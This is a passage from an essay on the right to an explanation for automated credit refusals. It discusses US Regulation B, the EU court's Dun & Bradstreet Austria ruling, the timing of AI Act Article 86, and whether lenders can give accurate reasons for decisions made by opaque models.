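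An explanation of this sort is usually an argument for the answer. Readers who know the subject can check it, and in Kim's experiment even readers who didn't could notice the contradictions. Chenglei Si and colleagues (2023) tried to make checking easier by having a language model argue both for and against a claim. Their 80 participants relied too much on one-sided explanations when these were wrong. Seeing both sides reduced this overreliance, but people still didn't do significantly better than with a search engine.

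None of these experiments asked people to contest a decision about their own lives. To contest a refusal, Marta needs something in it to dispute, someone with the authority to change the result, and time to reach that person. A short, dull letter stating her recorded income might help her more than one that makes her feel she understands the model.

### What lenders must tell people in the United States

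The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and Regulation B sets out the details. As Broniatowski quotes it, a lender must disclose its principal reasons and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored." The lender may either send the reasons with the refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

Under the regulation, "You didn't meet our internal standards" isn't a specific enough reason, and neither is "your score was too low". If Marta's lender uses a scoring system, its reasons must come from the facts that the system scored.

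In other ways the rules require very little. The official commentary says that a list of more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender needn't explain how or why a fact counted against her. The notice may say "length of residence" without saying that hers was too short. In one of the commentary's examples, a lender must disclose the age of a car if it was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. This gives her a true reason but doesn't help her judge whether it is sensible. The screen 1,366 pixels wide would also be an acceptable reason to state, though other laws might restrict its use.

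### A ten-euro phone contract

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what that phrase means. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

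The data protection authority ordered the company to explain the assessment, and the company replied that its trade secrets entitled it to say no more. It had told CK that it gave equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. In 2019 an Austrian court found that this didn't let her understand how the company had produced her score. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, then decided that the company had already done enough, although the company had told CK nothing new.

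There was another oddity. The score that the company disclosed to CK indicated very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. When she went back to court, an expert drew up a list of what she would need to make sense of this:

- her data and the mathematical formula
- the value the formula gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value
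- scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account

The Court of Justice started instead from the purpose of the information. The GDPR lets people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. The Court concluded that CK has a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company must tell her which of her data it used and how, even if its calculations are complicated.

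The Court added that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Austrian court must decide whether it is enough in her case. The company must also explain the difference between the score it gave her and the one that led to the refusal.

Most people would have found the expert's list hard to read, but a mathematician helping CK could have used it to catch a false explanation. A short explanation in plain words is easier to understand but harder to check. The Court partly dealt with this by having a data protection authority or a court do the checking when a company says that the information includes trade secrets. The company must hand over the alleged secrets, and the authority or court decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow a blanket rule like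 Austria's, which normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender can't always avoid it by having an officer sign the letter, because the same Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. But if the officer really weighs the score against other factors, Marta may have to rely on another law.

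### Article 86 and its uncertain date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could fill that gap. It covers decisions based on a high-risk AI system's output, even if a person makes the final decision. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the text, which lets the affected person obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Mondaq (2026) includes credit assessment among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act.

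Read literally, the EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act didn't change Article 86's starting date of 2 August 2026. Before the amendment, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave that date. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), doesn't mention Article 86 among the provisions it postpones. It moves Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*, which uses the amended text. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026.

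It is less clear whether Marta can use the right yet. The Omnibus postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so her lender could argue that its model doesn't count as high-risk until December 2027. When a system is already in use before the high-risk rules apply, the Act generally covers its operator only if the design changes significantly after they do. So if her lender doesn't significantly change its model's design, it might never owe her an explanation under Article 86.

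Marta could reply that Parliament and the Council chose which sections to delay and left this one out, and that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. The lender's argument about older systems looks stronger, because the wording it relies on covers the whole Act, not just the postponed sections. Until a court or the Commission settles the matter, she would be wiser to rely on the GDPR where it applies.

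She may also not know there is anything to ask about. Article 26(11) of the Act separately requires that people be told when a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them, but that duty is in one of the postponed sections.

Even when Article 86 clearly applies, people will disagree about how much detail it requires. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organization, says explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A lender could read "main elements" more narrowly and list two or three factors without explaining how they combined.

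### Can a lender explain a model that nobody understands?

None of these laws requires a lender to use a model that anyone can follow. A lender that uses the 50,000-weight network may comply if it sends Marta a letter that explains well why it refused her, while one that uses the two-question tree breaks the rules if it refuses her and gives no reasons when she is entitled to them.

Zerilli would see nothing wrong with that in principle. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli considers explanations meant to show whether a decision was justified. People normally justify decisions by citing beliefs and aims, without describing what happened in their brains. A judge might say she gave a light sentence because she believed the offender was sorry and wanted to rehabilitate him. Zerilli argues that an explanation of a model can often show whether a decision was justified if it has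 roughly this form and tracks how the model behaves, even when no complete and faithful account supports it. Marta's letter might describe the network as if it aimed to avoid defaults and took her low income as a sign that she would default.

The comparison with the judge is fair, but the requirement that a reason track the model's behaviour is harder to meet than it sounds. The reason must also hold in other cases, and the engineer's few tests on one applicant can't show that it does.

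The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has taken a stricter position. Its 2022 circular says that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. The bureau can withdraw this guidance without changing Regulation B, but the interpretation follows naturally from a rule that requires accuracy. It is also consistent with the EU court's view that complexity doesn't remove the duty to explain.

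How much understanding the duty requires depends on the explanation. A single counterfactual requires almost none, because the engineer's test with a guarantor is enough to establish it. As long as the network always gives the same answer to the same facts, the lender can promise Marta that the sentence about the guarantor is true, and a regulator could quickly repeat the test. If the lender used a chatbot whose answers vary between runs, it would have to repeat the test many times and tell her how often the guarantor made a difference.

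Naming principal reasons is harder, because the lender has to claim that these facts mattered more than the other 198. Methods such as LIME and SHAP can give different answers about which facts mattered most, and a lender that doesn't know how the network works has little basis for choosing between them. Explaining the procedure and principles that the network actually applied is harder still, unless a court accepts a counterfactual instead.

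Marta was also an easy case, because either of two changes would have got her the loan. Another applicant might score 0.38 because 60 facts each count slightly against him, and no single change would raise his score to the 0.50 he needs. Giving him only four reasons would mislead him, but a list of all 60 would be useless to him.

A readable model can produce a refusal like that too. An applicant with five favourable facts out of 20 has no small set of principal reasons for his refusal under the rule that requires at least 11. But a lender that understands the rule can tell him that he needed 11 and had five, and enclose the list of facts. It can't give a comparable explanation for a refusal by a network it doesn't understand.
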